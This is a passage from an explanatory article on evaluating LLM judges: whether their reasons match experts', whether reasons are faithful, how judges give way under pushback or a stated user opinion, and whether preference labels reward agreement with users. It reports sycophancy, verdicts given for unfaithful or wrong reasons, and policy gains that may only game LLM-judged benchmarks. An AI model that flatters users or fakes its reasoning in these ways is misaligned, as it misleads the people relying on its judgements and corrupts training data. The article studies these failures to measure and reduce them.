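OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 identified the missing name, the excess length and B's own omission, so it scored 3/4. o3-mini scored 0/4. It praised B for its emoji, its clear labels and its heading "Under 100 Characters", which it accepted without counting the characters.

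Three of A's four slogans run over 100 characters, but only because of their hashtags. The user never said whether the limit meant characters or words. A judge that counted words would have found no slogan over the limit and lost a point for a reasonable interpretation.

### How much the best judges recover

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models released over about a year. The models' verdicts agreed with the experts' on roughly 76% to 82% of pairs, a range too narrow to tell the models apart. Rationale consistency was between about 0.2 and 0.4, with GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro among the highest. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. The average pair has 4.4 expert points, so even the best models recovered fewer than two of them on average.

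The paper calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually describes a model that behaves well during training because it has a hidden goal to pursue later. Nothing in these results suggests that o3-mini had such a goal, and it wrote its poor reasons openly.

A score of 0.4 is also hard to interpret without knowing what a human expert would score. Each list pools the comments of three experts, who did not all make the same points. In one of the paper's examples, a user insists that a British minister admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The pooled list contains three criticisms of the weaker answer: it makes an unsupported claim, fails to refute the user's premise and includes an irrelevant discussion of metaphor. In the comments the paper reprints, one of the three experts mentions only the unsupported claim. That expert would score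 0.33 against the pooled list, which is below the best judges' average.

The lists also have gaps, because Wang and colleagues told GPT-5 to keep only problems and errors. A list therefore can't directly record that an answer won because it was vivid or kind. A judge that gives such a reason gets credit only if the matching model counts it as a criticism of the other answer.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a more forgiving measure and found much better results for the strongest models. It measured the share of correct verdicts whose rationale doesn't give the decisive reason for the preference. On HelpSteer3, this share was 11.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning switched on and 5.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, but 59.0% for RRM-32B, a model trained specifically to judge. Strong judges therefore seem to find the main reason in about nine out of ten correct verdicts, and much of what they miss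 in Wang and colleagues' test is probably secondary.

That conclusion depends on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations, did the matching and got the best score. Human annotators checked its matching on 53 cases, where it had an F1 score of 0.90 out of 1. It based the HelpSteer3 explanations on the experts' comments, but for the other two datasets it had to infer a reason from the label alone, so a judge that reasons like Gemini would have an advantage there.

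### How reliable the matching is

Wang and colleagues checked their matching model, Qwen3 Plus, against DeepSeek-R1. The two gave nearly identical average scores to each judge (R² = 0.983). This makes the ranking of judges more credible, but both models could be lenient in the same way.

One of the published cases suggests that they might. The question was how to stop futurize, a tool for converting Python code, from adding certain import lines. The experts criticised answer B for not mentioning that the option it recommended was undocumented, and answer A for not suggesting that option. A judge trained with Wang and colleagues' method wrote that the option did not exist, and the matching model counted this as the experts' point that it was undocumented. It also paired a remark about adjusting imports by hand with the experts' criticism of A. The judge scored 75%, although at least two of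 its three matches look wrong.

Errors like these matter more in training than in ranking, because each one rewards a particular piece of reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains judges on how similar their critiques are to human ones, and reports that this signal is 85.71% accurate.

### Rewarding the verdict and the reasons together

When developers train a judge by reinforcement learning, the usual reward is 1 for a verdict that matches the human label and 0 for any other. Wang and colleagues multiplied this by a score for the reasons:

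reward = verdict score × reasons score.

The reasons score is average precision, a measure from research on search engines that gives more credit to matches near the top of a list. At each position where the judge's reason matches an expert point, the calculation takes the share of reasons up to there that matched. It then adds up these shares and divides by the number of expert points. Suppose the experts made four points. If the judge's first, second and fourth reasons match, it scores

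(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.69.

If its third, fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it scores

(1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 = 0.36.

The judge gets no reward in either case if its verdict is wrong. One weakness is that extra guesses at the end of the list may add a match while barely lowering the reward, and the researchers did not fix the list's length during training.

The next table compares this reward with the usual one. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect subtle differences in quality despite differences in style. The two benchmark columns show results for the larger of two Qwen3 models.

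| Training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | Rationale consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | not reported | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Reward for verdict × reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% | 37.2% | 25.3% |

The paper's main reported improvement in rationale consistency, from 25% to 37%, is measured against the untrained model. Training on verdicts alone lowered consistency to 21%, so the paper's method scored 16 points higher than verdict-only training.

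More worryingly, the judge's reasons got worse even as it kept getting better at choosing the right answer. Before training, 94% of its reasons cited concrete evidence from the answers, but after verdict-only training 45% did. The share that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Checking evidence takes effort, and the training did not reward it. Lai and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure. On HelpSteer3, verdict-only training raised a Qwen judge's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with the wrong reason rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded correct verdicts only if the reason was also right, accuracy reached 76.3% and that share fell to 29.2%.

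The gain from rewarding reasons looks narrower. The training lists came from the same dataset as the HelpSteer3 test, so the judge could have learned which faults those experts tend to mention. On creative writing, where different people had written the explanations, the trained judge scored only 1.4 points above the untrained model, a difference that could easily be chance with 207 test pairs. Rewarding reasons did prevent most of the damage that verdict-only training caused there, but there is little sign that the judge learned to reason more like experts in general.

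### Whether the policy improves too

Wang and colleagues also used their judges to train policies, which they tested on the second version of Arena-Hard. On creative writing, the policy trained with the reasons-trained judge scored 69.1%, compared with 62.0% for the one trained with the verdict-only judge. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error. An LLM judge scores Arena-Hard, so the creative-writing gain may partly reflect preferences it shares with the reasons-trained judge.

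Lai and colleagues' results give more reason for caution, because a program can score some of their tests. They trained their policy, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with the best of their judges that had been trained on reasons.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.6 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 67.6 | 67.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 60.9 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.8 | 49.4 |
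| IFBench (following instructions) | 32.0 | 31.6 |
| WildBench (general requests) | 72.8 | 92.6 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (general requests) | 26.5 | 60.2 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 42.9 | 55.7 |

The policy improved only on the last three benchmarks, which use LLM judges, and did slightly worse on every test with checkable answers. The gains may still be real, since the training prompts were ordinary chat requests, where the policy had more room to improve. The reasons-trained judge also did better than the verdict-only one on average (61.7 against 59.4). But human raters would have to compare the answers to establish how much of the improvement is real.

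A judge's poor reasons may still predict that a policy trained with it will do badly. RRM-32B and an untrained Qwen judge had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, but RRM-32B gave the wrong reason far more often. When Lai and colleagues trained a policy with each, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with the Qwen judge kept improving while the quality of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Across all their judges, the share of pairs where the judge got both the verdict and the reason right correlated with the trained policy's performance at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. They tested only a handful of judges, most of them variants of the same Qwen models, so the size of the correlation is uncertain.

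### Expert-like reasons and faithful reasons

Matching an expert's reasons is different from being faithful. When o3-mini praised B's heading and labels, it may have accurately reported what swayed it. If so, its rationale was faithful, and the problem was how it judged. A trained judge can give an expert's reasons even if they didn't produce its verdict, because its reward depends on writing what experts would write. Wang and colleagues' training prompt tells the judge to predict which answer expert annotators will prefer.

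An experiment in their appendix shows how a judge can learn reasons and verdicts separately. They added the two scores instead of multiplying them, with a weight of 0.8 on the reasons and 0.2 on the verdict, so perfect reasons with the wrong verdict earn 0.8 instead of zero. The resulting judge did slightly better on both benchmarks, with 87.8% on RM-Bench and 83.1% on JudgeBench. But its reasons contradicted its own verdict in 16.5% of cases, compared with 0.9% for the judge trained on the product.

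In those cases, the listed reasons cannot have decided the verdict, yet the judge was the more accurate of the two. A higher benchmark score after training on reasons is therefore not evidence that the reasons are faithful. The 0.9% figure is reassuring about contradictions, but it doesn't show that the reasons are faithful either, because a judge can still choose first and find matching reasons afterwards.

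A better test would change the evidence the judge cites. In the advertising example, deleting A's hashtags brings every slogan under 100 characters. If the length limit influenced o3, it should drop its complaint about length, and its preference for B should weaken. If it drops the complaint but prefers B as strongly as before, the limit probably had little to do with its choice. A single pair would prove little, since o3 also gave other reasons, but a team could repeat the edit on many pairs.

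Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran part of such a test in *Judging the Justification*. They edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the judge's assessment of that issue changed in its rationale. With their training method, a small Llama judge changed its assessment in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%. Both of their measures concern what the judge wrote, not whether its verdict followed from it, and the researchers acknowledge that the results do not establish faithfulness.

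Their method also suggests that at least some of what makes reasons expert-like comes from checking the answers more carefully, rather than from imitating experts. It uses no expert explanations. Instead, other models check whether a rationale's claims are true, whether it covers the important differences and whether it supports the verdict. The judge's agreement with HelpSteer3's expert points still rose from 0.21 to 0.26, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

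### Asking another model to audit the reasoning

Expert explanations are expensive, and Li and colleagues had them for only 12,000 of their 60,000 training pairs. A cheaper option is to have a second model check the judge's reasoning for mistakes.

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, tested how well models do this. They took 450 mathematical solutions, with a median of 13 steps, in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model then rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that it looked plausible but no longer followed. Mittal and Arike call reasoning faithful if each step follows from the last and no essential step is missing, so their test measures whether the reasoning is sound, not whether it produced the answer.

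They ran two tests on three models. In one, the model received the solution up to a given step and judged whether that step followed. In the other, it received the whole solution and identified which step, if any, was broken. They repeated both tests on the original solutions to count false alarms.

| Model | Broken step detected | False alarms on sound steps | Broken step located in full solution | False alarms on sound solutions |
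|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

Detecting a broken step was much easier than locating it. Even on full solutions, the models reported a problem in 88% to 94% of the broken ones, but they often picked the wrong step. Their guesses were too early on average. False alarms may explain this, since a model that objects to a sound step near the start picks that step instead of the broken one later on.

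An auditor that raises this many false alarms would be hard to use on mostly sound reasoning. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 solutions contain a broken step. o4-mini would flag about 94 of those and about 364 of the 900 sound ones, so only about one flag in five would be right. Some of the false alarms may be defensible, because a correct step can still skip some working, but the team would have to read them all to find out.

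The models also overrated incomplete reasoning. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the middle steps, about two fifths of the whole solution, and asked the models to score its completeness from 0 to 4. With the most steps deleted, the average scores were 2.9 to 3.3, against a reference score of 2.2. GPT-4.1 supplied the reference scores after seeing the full solution and the deleted steps, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but all three models scored above the reference at every level of deletion. A solution can still read smoothly with steps missing, and *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that fluent reasoning led weak judges to accept wrong answers and that polished but misleading reasoning could fool strong ones.

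All three models date from 2025, but newer ones have had trouble with longer records. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in records of AI agents' work, which averaged around 30 steps. The best results were 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on computer use. A model with 4 billion parameters did better after training on human-labelled mistakes, so the difficulty comes at least partly from a lack of such training. Having models discuss their verdicts may also help. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a group of open-weight models that did this found more reasoning defects than single models from Anthropic and Google.

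The latest models may be considerably better. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra located errors in incorrect solutions, and a second OpenAI model confirmed 42 of the 48 sampled. However, the second model may make the same mistakes as Astra. The check also covered only errors that Astra had reported in solutions already known to be wrong, so it couldn't show which errors Astra missed or how often it would report errors in sound reasoning.

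Even an error that an auditor locates correctly may not affect the verdict. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced errors through models' reasoning and found that 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. Similarly, an auditor's objection to a judge's reasoning is a reason to recheck the verdict, not proof that it is wrong. Before relying on an auditor, a team can test it on its own data with Mittal and Arike's method, planting errors in some expert-approved rationales and leaving others unchanged. The altered rationales show how many errors the auditor misses, and the unchanged ones show how many it falsely reports.

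## Testing whether the judge gives way when challenged

Telling a judge that someone disagrees with its verdict is a poor way to recheck the verdict, because the judge may change it whether or not the objection is right. Of the two answers about the rectangular prism, a judge that does the division will choose 6 decimetres. If the person asking then says they preferred the other answer, the verdict should stay the same because the arithmetic hasn't changed. A judge is sycophantic when it shifts its verdict towards the person's stated belief at the expense of accuracy.

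The opinion can also come before the verdict, for example when a developer says in the prompt that they expect answer B to win. This is more likely in preference data, where a judge usually sees each pair once and nobody replies to the verdict.

### Setting up the test

The team first records the judge's verdict in a new conversation that contains no opinion. It then shows the judge the same item with one added line saying that the person asking favours the opposite verdict, and records the verdict again. The line should not give a reason, a source or a correction, because any of these could justify changing the verdict. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how far a model's answers follow the user's stated support for a claim. It uses prompts written to avoid new evidence and filters out any that still contain some.

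Some verdicts will change between reruns even when nobody challenges the judge. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) therefore pairs every challenge with a control, which replays the same conversation without the challenging line.

The team then counts corrupting changes, which turn a right verdict into a wrong one, separately from corrective changes, which do the reverse. *FIGS* (2026) points out that SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, includes both in its overall sycophancy rate, so a model that fixes a mistake after a valid challenge looks more sycophantic.

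*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures both the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons when the user pushes back without new information and the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when the user supplies relevant evidence. A judge that never changes its verdict would get a perfect result on the first measure and fail the second completely.

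The wording of the challenge also matters. Huang and Zhang tested 11 frontier models over about 760,000 replays, using some challenges that asserted the opposite verdict and others that only questioned the verdict. The models' rankings under the two kinds of challenge were almost unrelated, so a team that tests only one kind may choose a judge that is weak against the other.

### Nine judges under pressure

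The broadest test of this kind on judges is *Jagged Judges*, which researchers at Meta published in August 2026. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a chatbot's response was safe, whether a text was toxic and whether an AI had written it. Each question had two versions, one with two possible verdicts and one with a scale from 1 to 5, where only a move of at least two points counted as a change. No task involved choosing between two answers, so judges may change their verdicts more or less often on preference pairs.

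The researchers recorded the judge's first verdict and then tried to disturb it in three ways. The mildest changes, which added no information, were rerunning the prompt, inserting a random string of characters, and swapping the order of two opposing arguments. The researchers then used scripted pushback, which ranged from mild doubt to counterarguments and invented claims that experts disagreed. Finally, a second language model tried for up to ten turns to change the verdict, adapting its arguments to each reply.

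Trivial changes altered 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The study's headline figures are 25–71% for scripted pushback and 62–91% for the persuading model. It presents these two ranges as rates for every model, but they match the range across tasks in its results, averaged over the nine judges. The strongest scripted pushback changed 25% of two-way verdicts on toxicity and 71% of those on AI authorship. The persuading model's 62% and 91% come from the five-point versions of the same two tasks.

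Averaged over the scripted challenges, GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts on the first turn and Claude 4.6 Sonnet changed 26%. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 7%, barely more than it did under trivial changes.

Three models took turns as the persuader, and the headline count includes a verdict if *any* of them changed it. Averaged over the three, about half of the verdicts had changed by the tenth turn. That rate is still high, but it is closer to what a judge would face from a single determined opponent.

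Except for the AI-authorship texts, the researchers had also selected items on which judges were likely to be uncertain. When they repeated one safety task on an unfiltered sample, scripted pressure changed 12–20% of verdicts instead of 18–29%, while the persuader's rate barely changed (70.3% compared with 69.7%). Easy items seem to protect a judge much better against scripted objections than against an opponent that adapts, although this check covered only one task.

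### A steady judge can be easy to persuade

Claude 4.6 Opus was the most stable of the nine judges under trivial changes, altering about 2% of its verdicts. Under sustained pressure, it changed 44%, the fourth-highest rate. Testing it only with reruns and swapped answers would not have revealed how often it gives way when challenged.

The other judges follow a similar pattern. Grok 4.1 Reasoning changed 11.7% of its verdicts when the researchers repeated the prompt, more than any other judge, but it also resisted pressure best, keeping 81% of its verdicts on average. Across all nine judges, those that changed more verdicts on reruns tended to keep more under pressure (rank correlation 0.73). Nine judges are too few to establish that noisy judges are generally harder to persuade, but the result gives no support for using reruns as a substitute for the pressure test.

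Built-in reasoning may explain why some judges kept more of their verdicts than others. The three most resistant judges, Grok 4.1 Reasoning and Google's two Gemini models, were the only ones run with it switched on. They kept 79–81% of their verdicts, while the other six kept 42–70%. The closely related ordinary version of Grok 4.1 kept 65%, which suggests that reasoning helped. The Claude and OpenAI models may therefore have scored low partly because the researchers ran them without it.

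The scale affected the results too. Mild doubt changed 14% of two-way verdicts on the first turn but only 0.5% of five-point ones, at least partly because a move from 4 to 3 did not count as a change. Two-way verdicts tended to become stricter, for example by moving from "safe" to "unsafe", while five-point scores tended to become more lenient. Challenging a safety judge could therefore make its labels stricter or more lenient on average, depending on the scale.

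### Whether pressure favours the wrong answer

*Jagged Judges* concludes that pressure nearly always does more harm than good. On the five datasets with known labels, 56–63% of the verdict changes under scripted pressure were from right to wrong, as were 70% of the changes caused by the persuader. The researchers infer that sycophancy consistently outweighs accurate reassessment.

Most of this could follow from simple arithmetic. A judge that is right on 80 of 100 items has 80 verdicts that a change can spoil and only 20 that it can fix. If the judge reverses 30% of all its verdicts, regardless of whether they are right, 24 become wrong and 6 become right. Its accuracy falls to

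80 − 24 + 6 = 62%,

and 80% of the changes are corrupting, although the judge has no special attraction to error.

More generally, let *a* be the judge's initial accuracy, *c* the share of its right verdicts that change and *w* the share of its wrong verdicts that change. When there are only two possible verdicts,

accuracy after pressure = a(1 − c) + (1 − a)w.

Pressure improves accuracy only if w/c is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the judge's accuracy before it is challenged, and w and c are the rates at which it changes wrong and correct verdicts. At 80% accuracy, the judge would have to be more than four times as likely to change a wrong verdict as a correct one. At 95%, it would have to be more than 19 times as likely.

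Kim and Khashabi (2025) provide measured values for *c* and *w* in *Challenging the Evaluator*. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then presented another model's conflicting answer, with its full reasoning, as an objection from the user. They chose the questions so that the original answer was right about half the time, and whenever it was wrong, the objection was right. On average, the models gave up 45.2% of their right answers and 66.4% of their wrong ones. The following table applies those rates to judges with different initial accuracies.

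| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of changes that are corrupting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 41% |
| 65% | 59% | 56% |
| 80% | 57% | 73% |
| 95% | 55% | 93% |

The judge in every row responds to objections in the same way, and it gives up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Yet objections improve its accuracy in the first row and greatly reduce it in the last. A team therefore cannot tell from the share of corrupting changes whether a judge tends to move toward wrong answers unless it also knows how accurate the judge was on the same items before the objections.

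In *Jagged Judges*, what a corrupting share of about 60% means depends on how accurate the judges were before they were challenged. If they started at 60% accuracy, they would have changed right and wrong verdicts equally readily. At 80%, they would have changed wrong verdicts almost three times as readily as right ones, and at 50%, pressure would have pushed them towards error. The items were selected for uncertainty, which probably lowered the judges' accuracy, so their accuracy on ordinary items cannot show which case applies.

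The higher share under the persuading model has a similar explanation. If a judge first gives up the verdicts it is least sure of, those will include many of its mistakes. A stronger opponent also reverses verdicts the judge is surer of, which are more often right. If it reversed every verdict, the corrupting share would equal the judge's initial accuracy.

The study also treats weak evidence of improvement as evidence of harm. Only 3 of its 60 combinations of dataset, scale and pressure had a significantly corrective effect, yet it concludes that challenges reduced accuracy in all the others. Some of those 57 results may be too evenly balanced to show an effect in either direction.

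The practical warning still applies despite these objections. Teams use a judge because it is right much more often than wrong, so changing its verdicts indiscriminately does harm. The cause, whether sycophancy or indecision, matters mainly for choosing a remedy.

### Separating sycophancy from reasonable updating

A user's opinion can be evidence. If a programmer who has used a tool for years says that an answer about it is wrong, the judge should become somewhat less confident in that answer. This adjustment is hard to distinguish from a tendency to agree with the user.

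Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate sycophancy from a model's response to other people's opinions by comparing its answers to three versions of a prompt. The first gives some evidence and asks how likely an outcome is. The second adds that a named third party believes the outcome will occur, and the third attributes the same belief to the user. The change in the model's estimate from the first to the second measures its response to somebody holding that belief. Any further change in the third is due to the belief being the user's, and the researchers treat it as sycophancy.

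They measure the extra influence on the log-odds scale:

ln(p_user / (1 − p_user)) − ln(p_third / (1 − p_third)),

where p_third and p_user are the model's probabilities in the second and third versions. The tasks were predicting how conversations would end and judging whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable.

The control changes which models look sycophantic. From the neutral version to the user version, GPT-4o-mini shifted by 0.40 and Microsoft's Phi-4 by 0.29. But GPT-4o-mini had already shifted by 0.32 when a third party held the belief, so the user added only 0.08, compared with 0.20 for Phi-4. If GPT-4o-mini started at 50%, it would move to 58% when a third party holds the belief and 60% when the user does. The smallest Llama model in the study hardly responded to the third party but would have moved from 50% to 76% for the user.

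Atwell and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning only one person's opinion may hint that the user shares it, so some sycophancy could already be present in the second version and the comparison would understate it. The comparison could also overstate sycophancy when the user plausibly knows more than the third party, because the user's opinion then deserves more weight. The models were small or old, and none of them was judging preference pairs.

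A second measure in *BASIL* asks whether the user's opinion moves a model away from its own best estimate. The researchers elicit the model's starting probability for an outcome X and how likely the evidence E would be with and without X. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should have reached:

P(X given E) = P(E given X)P(X) / [P(E given X)P(X) + P(E given not X)P(not X)].

For example, if X has a prior probability of 50% and the evidence is twice as likely if X is true as if it is false, the updated probability should be 67%. A model that gives 75%, then 85% when the user favours X, has moved further from the correct value. If it instead gives 55%, then 65%, it has moved closer, but only because its shift towards the user's view partly offsets its initial underestimate.

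Atwell and colleagues report that sycophancy increased error in models' overconfident estimates and generally reduced it in their underconfident ones. The first result is true by definition, because it covers estimates that were already too high and then rose. Measuring error against Bayes' rule is still useful where no correct answer exists, but agreement with the rule shows only that a model's probabilities are consistent with each other.

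To adapt the test for judging, a team can have the judge compare each pair three times, once with no stated opinion, once with a note that another reviewer prefers B, and once with a note that the person asking prefers B. On half of the pairs, the notes should favour A instead, so that the team does not mistake a general bias towards B for sycophancy. If the judge moves towards the stated preference on 7% of pairs when it comes from a reviewer and 15% when it comes from the person asking, then attributing the preference to the person asking rather than to a reviewer adds about 8 percentage points.

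*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reports related comparisons on newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The experiments added support for a wrong option to multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but they followed an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, even more often. Telling the models that the user would see the answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference. Much of what looks like an attempt to please the user may therefore be a general tendency to trust whatever the prompt contains.

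This makes the problem harder to train or prompt away. In a further test, half of the suggested answers were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the prompt described the source of the suggestion as reliable, these rates rose to 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most of the well-supported corrections. Instructions against sycophancy made models less likely to adopt suggestions from both the user and the reliable source, and the two effects moved together, with a correlation of 0.87 for the frontier models.

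When a judge labels data, even reasonable updating on a reviewer's opinion can be unwelcome. If the opinion influences the verdict, the label partly copies it, and a team that later combines the label with the reviewer's opinion will count that opinion twice. The judge is most useful as a source of independent information, so the team has good reason to withhold reviewers' opinions from it.

### Disagreement within a panel as a warning

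A team can identify the verdicts most likely to change under pressure without pressuring the judge on every item. In *Jagged Judges*, the best predictor was how evenly the nine judges had split before any pressure. Stability under pressure had an average rank correlation of 0.59 with the size of the majority, compared with 0.42 with stability on reruns and 0.37 with stability when the arguments changed places. Larger majorities went with fewer changes in all 84 combinations of task and pressure, although the relationship was close to zero in one.

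Judges give way partly because some items are ambiguous for people too. On one safety dataset, the strongest scripted pressure changed 37% of two-way verdicts where human annotators had disagreed and 27% where they had been unanimous. A changed verdict is less worrying when annotators had disagreed, because the reference label is itself uncertain. The study did not put human raters under the same pressure, so it cannot show whether they would have changed fewer verdicts.

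Agreement within a panel is less informative because judges share errors. Kohli's nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of these, so all nine chose the same wrong answer on 29 items. Pressure can also shift a judge's verdicts on items where it seems certain. In Huang and Zhang's study, such items made up about half of those that pressure affected most.

*JuryProbe* (2026) addresses this weakness for factual claims. It estimates when the judges on a panel are likely to accept the same false statement and checks those cases against evidence, even if the judges agree. A team can do something similar on a small scale by checking a random sample of unanimous verdicts against a source.

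The panel can also be smaller than nine. In Kohli's data, five judges supplied about 90% of the independent information that all nine did. A few judges from different companies may therefore be enough to find contested items, and the team can spend the rest of its budget on human labels.

### Keeping the opinion out of the judgement

The simplest safeguard is to withhold the requester's opinion. The judging prompt should contain the question, the answers and the criteria, but nothing about which answer the requester expects to win or what an earlier reviewer decided. If the requester has relevant evidence, such as a page from a manual, the team can include it without saying which answer it is meant to support.

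Keeping an opinion out of the judge's prompt is more reliable than asking the judge to ignore it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested prompts that included information about earlier attempts and scores. Neither an explicit warning nor chain-of-thought reasoning reduced the effect of this information in the case tested.

Sometimes the opinion is part of the conversation being judged, as when a user asks a chatbot to confirm a mistaken belief. The judge needs to see that message to assess the answers, so the team has to test separately whether the judge's labels favour answers that agree with the user.

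When someone disputes a label, the team should start a new conversation so that the judge's earlier verdict doesn't influence it. The prompt should present both positions side by side, without identifying which one the judge chose before or who raised the objection. Kim and Khashabi tested much of this by giving models their own answer and a conflicting one in a single prompt. The models abandoned 31% of their correct answers, compared with 45% when the conflicting answer was presented as a user's objection. They also accepted fewer corrections, 56% instead of 66%, but the net result was slightly better. GPT-4o-mini was an exception and changed its answer more often in the side-by-side format.

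The phrasing of an objection could matter more than its content. When a user simply asserted that a different answer was correct, the models gave up 76% of their right answers, far more than when the objection included full reasoning. The longer objections came with an instruction to weigh the new argument against the earlier analysis, which may explain some of the difference. A team can remove the insistence by presenting the arguments side by side in a neutral prompt.

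Persuasive writing can still sway a judge that compares answers side by side. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied debates in which a judge chose between other models' answers. They define sycophancy in such a judge as echoing polished or confident answers without assessing them independently. Instructing the judge to be more or less agreeable made little difference to the overall results, perhaps because it had no single person to please. Still, when the debaters disagreed and at least one was right, the judge chose a wrong answer in 31–59% of cases, depending on the models and the questions.

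Human raters should settle contested items, starting with those on which the panel split most evenly. Like the judge, they should choose before seeing any other opinion, including a judge's verdict, because some raters in Zheng and colleagues' study were willing to change their choice after seeing GPT-4's.

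## Finding out whether the labels reward agreement with the user

A judge that keeps its verdict when challenged can still produce labels that favour agreeing with the user. If answers that confirm users' mistaken beliefs win even slightly too often, a model trained on the labels learns that agreement is rewarded. Human raters' labels can have the same fault, so a team has to test the dataset whoever labelled it.

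### Changing only the user's view

The cleanest test compares two answers that are equally correct and well written, and differ only in whether they agree with the user. Such pairs are hard to write for factual questions, because when the user is wrong, the answer that agrees is wrong too. A team can avoid this problem by keeping the same answers and changing the view the user states.

Suppose a user asks whether schools should ban phones, and one answer argues for a ban and the other against. In one version of the prompt the user favours a ban, and in the other the user opposes it. If raters choose the pro-ban answer 60% of the time in the first version and 50% in the second, they choose the anti-ban answer the other 50% of the time in the second. The answer that agrees with the user therefore wins 60% of the time in the first version and 50% in the second, or 55% on average. Without a bias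 towards agreement, the average would be 50% even if one answer were much better, because each answer agrees with the user in one version.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends changing the user's position in this way, showing the answers in both orders, and including questions with known answers. It also recommends measuring agreement and correctness separately, because an answer can be polite or admit uncertainty without endorsing a false belief.

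*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five public reward models on pairs of replies that were identical except for the answer they gave. In each prompt, the user asked a question and suggested an answer. Among questions where a reward model had favoured the right answer, a wrong suggestion from the user reversed its preference in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the reward model and the set of questions.

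The test is cheap to run on a judge, because the team only has to rerun the judge on the altered prompts. To test human labels, the team has to either pay raters to label the new versions or estimate the effect of agreement from existing labels.

### What existing labels reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took the second route. They used 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which crowdworkers had chosen the better answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected the choice when the others stayed the same. The regression predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same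 data.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. The regression controlled only for the features GPT-4 had labelled, so another quality that often accompanies agreement may explain part of the effect.

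Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on both human and AI labels. They wrote prompts stating 266 common misconceptions and compared the scores of answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user. The agreeing answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison was uneven because the correction gave no explanation, while the agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts as scored by a reward model. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

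Agreement is often the right response, so a preference for it is not necessarily a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) therefore separates users' valid claims from invalid ones. A language model rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows how often the chosen answer was more or less agreeable than the rejected one, with differences in percentage points.

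| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Difference | Difference for valid factual claims | Difference for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

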